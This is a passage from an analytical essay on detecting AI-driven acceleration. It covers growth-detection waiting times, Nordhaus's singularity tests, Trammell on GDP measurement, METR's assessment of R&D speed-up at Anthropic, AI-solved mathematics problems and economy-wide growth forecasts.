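| 1% a year | 20 years | 40 years |
| 2% a year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5% a year | 4 years | 8 years |
| 10% a year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 30% a year | 8 months | 16 months |

Doubling the growth rate halves the time needed to identify the shape of the growth path, while quadrupling the noise in the data only doubles that time. The shape of a very fast change would therefore be clear within a few years.

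These waits are minimums, because the rule assumes that we know the starting trend exactly and that errors don't build up. In reality a deep recession or a run of good inventions can shift TFP for good. In their exponential model, Jones and colleagues estimate that a typical shock of this kind moved American TFP by 3.2% a year between 1890 and 2022. With shocks of that size, a higher growth rate stands out from the old one only after about

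(2 × 3.2 / extra growth in percentage points)² years

A rise in growth from 2% to 3% would take about 40 years to confirm, or about ten if shocks were half as large. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2007 paper by Edge and co-authors, who found that the shifts in productivity growth in the 1970s and 1990s were hard to detect at the time.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Because a change in growth takes a long time to show, the economist William Nordhaus looked for other signs that should accompany faster growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, whether one is possible depends on how easily "information capital", such as computers and software, can replace labour and other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, information capital earns a growing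 share of income, and because the economy can produce more of this capital, growth speeds up.

In one simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more efficient every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth takes off after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes about 80%, so a rising capital share is one warning sign. Nordhaus checked six signs in American data.

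| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1, but uncertain | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
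| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Up overall, though not recently for computers | Positive |
| Productivity growth that the statistics miss in computing appears in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

Even the two positive signs were far from their thresholds. At the pace since 2000, capital's share would reach 80% around the end of the century, and information capital would take more than 100 years to dominate the capital stock. The version Nordhaus published in 2021 also found no singularity before 2100, according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*.

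The tests describe the economy of the 2010s better than they rule out a later change. Nordhaus extended past trends in a straight line, but in his simulation growth stays low for decades and then rises sharply. Growth could also accelerate without a rising capital share. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share stays near today's level while growth climbs slowly towards 19% a year. A feedback loop inside a few AI companies could also run for some time before information capital became a large part of the national total.

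Jones and Tonetti later found that information technology's share of American business income has fallen since the late 1990s, whereas Nordhaus's mechanism for a singularity requires that share to rise.

Nordhaus also examined 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929. People tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices were falling fastest. These are usually the goods whose production is improving fastest, so the economy's quickest improvements gradually counted for less in total growth. The effect was only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but a similar effect could be much larger after a burst of invention.

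### Faster technology with the same GDP growth

Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in output across all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that this average might barely change even if technology sped up enormously.

Suppose people at first buy only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year, so GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend more of their money on music. By the time they spend half on each, GDP growth has fallen to 3%, and it eventually approaches 1%. People are still better off than they would have been without the invention, because they have just as much food and have music as well.

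Better statistics would not fix this. Statisticians could in principle put a value on free software or home cooking, but a good's weight in GDP would still depend on how much people were spending on it when it became abundant. If people later gave up string quartets, they would have the same goods as if quartets had never been invented, yet measured GDP would be lower than if they had never been invented. TFP has the same problem because statisticians calculate it from GDP.

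In a more extreme example, which works much like Horii's example of medicines, the supply of every good becomes infinite at some date, which is later for newer goods. GDP nevertheless grows at a constant rate forever. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

This example relies on new goods arriving at a steady pace. If AI made everything in it happen ten times faster, including the arrival of new goods, GDP would also grow ten times faster. An acceleration would not show up in GDP only if AI changed the mix of innovation, for instance by creating a great variety of new goods whose supply grows slowly. Trammell accepts that the prospect of machines doing everything faster is a powerful argument for faster GDP growth, but notes that machines could also change the direction of innovation.

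If machines can do everything, Trammell's central guess is that growth reaches a rate millions of times higher than today's, by analogy with how fast some animals reproduce. But Trammell gives about even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. That includes a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently holds GDP back.

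A flat GDP growth rate would therefore be poor evidence that AI had achieved little. Trammell suggests different measures for different questions, such as energy use to track how fast civilization is depleting physical resources. Conversable Economist suggests that longer healthy lives could matter more than AI's effect on economic growth.

### AI research at Anthropic

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the first signs should appear inside AI companies. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees.

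METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR measured improvement with an index that combines scores on many tests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

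METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change, though it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping other AI developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

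The assessment is good evidence that AI research has become faster, but it doesn't show that the pace will keep rising, because a single increase fits all three outcomes. If the pace now stays at twice the old one, progress has had a lasting boost. Only further increases would show that the loop is accelerating. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that is a forecast.

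Anthropic's own figures show that its work is changing quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is less reliable because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models.

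Premise 3 requires AI that does research itself. METR's comparison starts in October 2025, but as late as March AI was completing only about 1% of the work on its own. So for much of that period, AI must have sped up research mainly by helping people, for example by writing their code. If the share of independent work keeps rising, the next year of data will be a better test of the feedback loop. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) already calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

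Progress in AI can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI, a research group, examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that three were accelerating. The best-fitting explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures almost as well, so the group could not determine a precise growth rate.

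We could learn more about this from better records from AI companies than from longer series of test scores. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With these reports and data on how fast software becomes more efficient, researchers could estimate r more accurately and check whether progress was still speeding up once spending stopped growing faster.

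### Mathematics and other fields of discovery

The change has been much larger in mathematics. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025, and the previous record was four in one year. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 working with Claude models.

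Results also come in large batches. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI published a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

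This is strong evidence that research in mathematics has sped up. The pace of 32 problems in six months is about 16 times the old yearly record. But that pace could last about a year at most on this list, because no more than 68 of the problems can still be open. When a powerful new method arrives, the rate of solutions on any fixed list of old problems will rise sharply and then fall, even if mathematics as a whole keeps accelerating. It would be evidence of compounding if each batch of results made the next one come faster, including on questions nobody had asked before.

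The evidence from other fields is mixed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note, compared rates of discovery before and after January 2026. The note dates from August, before the largest results in mathematics.

| Field | Before | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August | Sharp acceleration |
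| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by early August | Sharp acceleration |
| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July | Roughly doubled |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | Similar | None |

The number of discoveries can rise faster than their importance. In the first half of 2026, the number of known security flaws grew by 45%, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the gap could narrow later.

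The lack of acceleration in algorithms is more surprising. The note examined seven long-running efforts to make programs faster or better, including chess, data compression and the training of small AI models, and found no clear change in any. A computer can check progress in these areas, as it can check a proof in Lean, so automatic checking alone does not explain where AI has sped up discovery. Other possible explanations are that people have spent more on finding security flaws, that some problems suit AI better, and that companies keep their improvements secret.

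The software feedback loop depends on better algorithms, and if developers keep those secret, the most important case could go unseen. Public evidence on algorithms shows no clear sign of the loop. METR did find faster progress in its assessment of Anthropic, but based mostly on evidence that is not public.

Academic science as a whole had changed little by mid-2026. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined papers on the preprint server arXiv and found the fastest growth in artificial intelligence itself. Papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because each paper had more authors. These counts are a poor measure of the quality of the ideas, and they don't include the mathematical results of the following months. Still, they show no sign that the speed-up had spread beyond a few fields.

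### The whole economy

Faster growth in a small part of the economy adds little directly to total growth. If growth in software, which is about 2% of American GDP, rose from 5% to 50% a year, GDP growth would rise by only 0.9 percentage points, and by less if software's share of spending fell as software became cheaper. Larger gains would have to come from other industries that used the new software or discoveries.

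American incomes show no sign yet of breaking from their 2% growth trend. But the data in the main productivity studies end too early to show what current AI has done. The TFP series that Jones and colleagues used ends in 2022, and Jones and Tonetti's estimates of automation end in 2023.

Forecasts differ so much that some would be easy to test and others almost impossible. The next table applies the earlier formula to several of them, with typical shocks of 3.2% a year. The waits are rough, since shocks to GDP differ somewhat from shocks to TFP. The calculation also assumes that the extra growth arrives at once and stays constant.

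| Forecast | Extra growth (percentage points a year) | Time before it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | Less than 0.1 | Over 4,000 years |
| Aghion and Bunel, over ten years | 0.7 | About 80 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case, by about 2060 | 1 | About 40 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case, by 2030 | 4 | About 3 years |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | 28 | Less than a year |

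Steady growth so far shows that explosive growth has not yet begun in the economy as a whole. It is almost no evidence for or against the slower forecasts, under which growth would stay within its normal range for decades. If growth is still near 2% in the mid-2030s, the fast case will look wrong, unless technology has changed in the way Trammell describes and GDP does not reflect the change.
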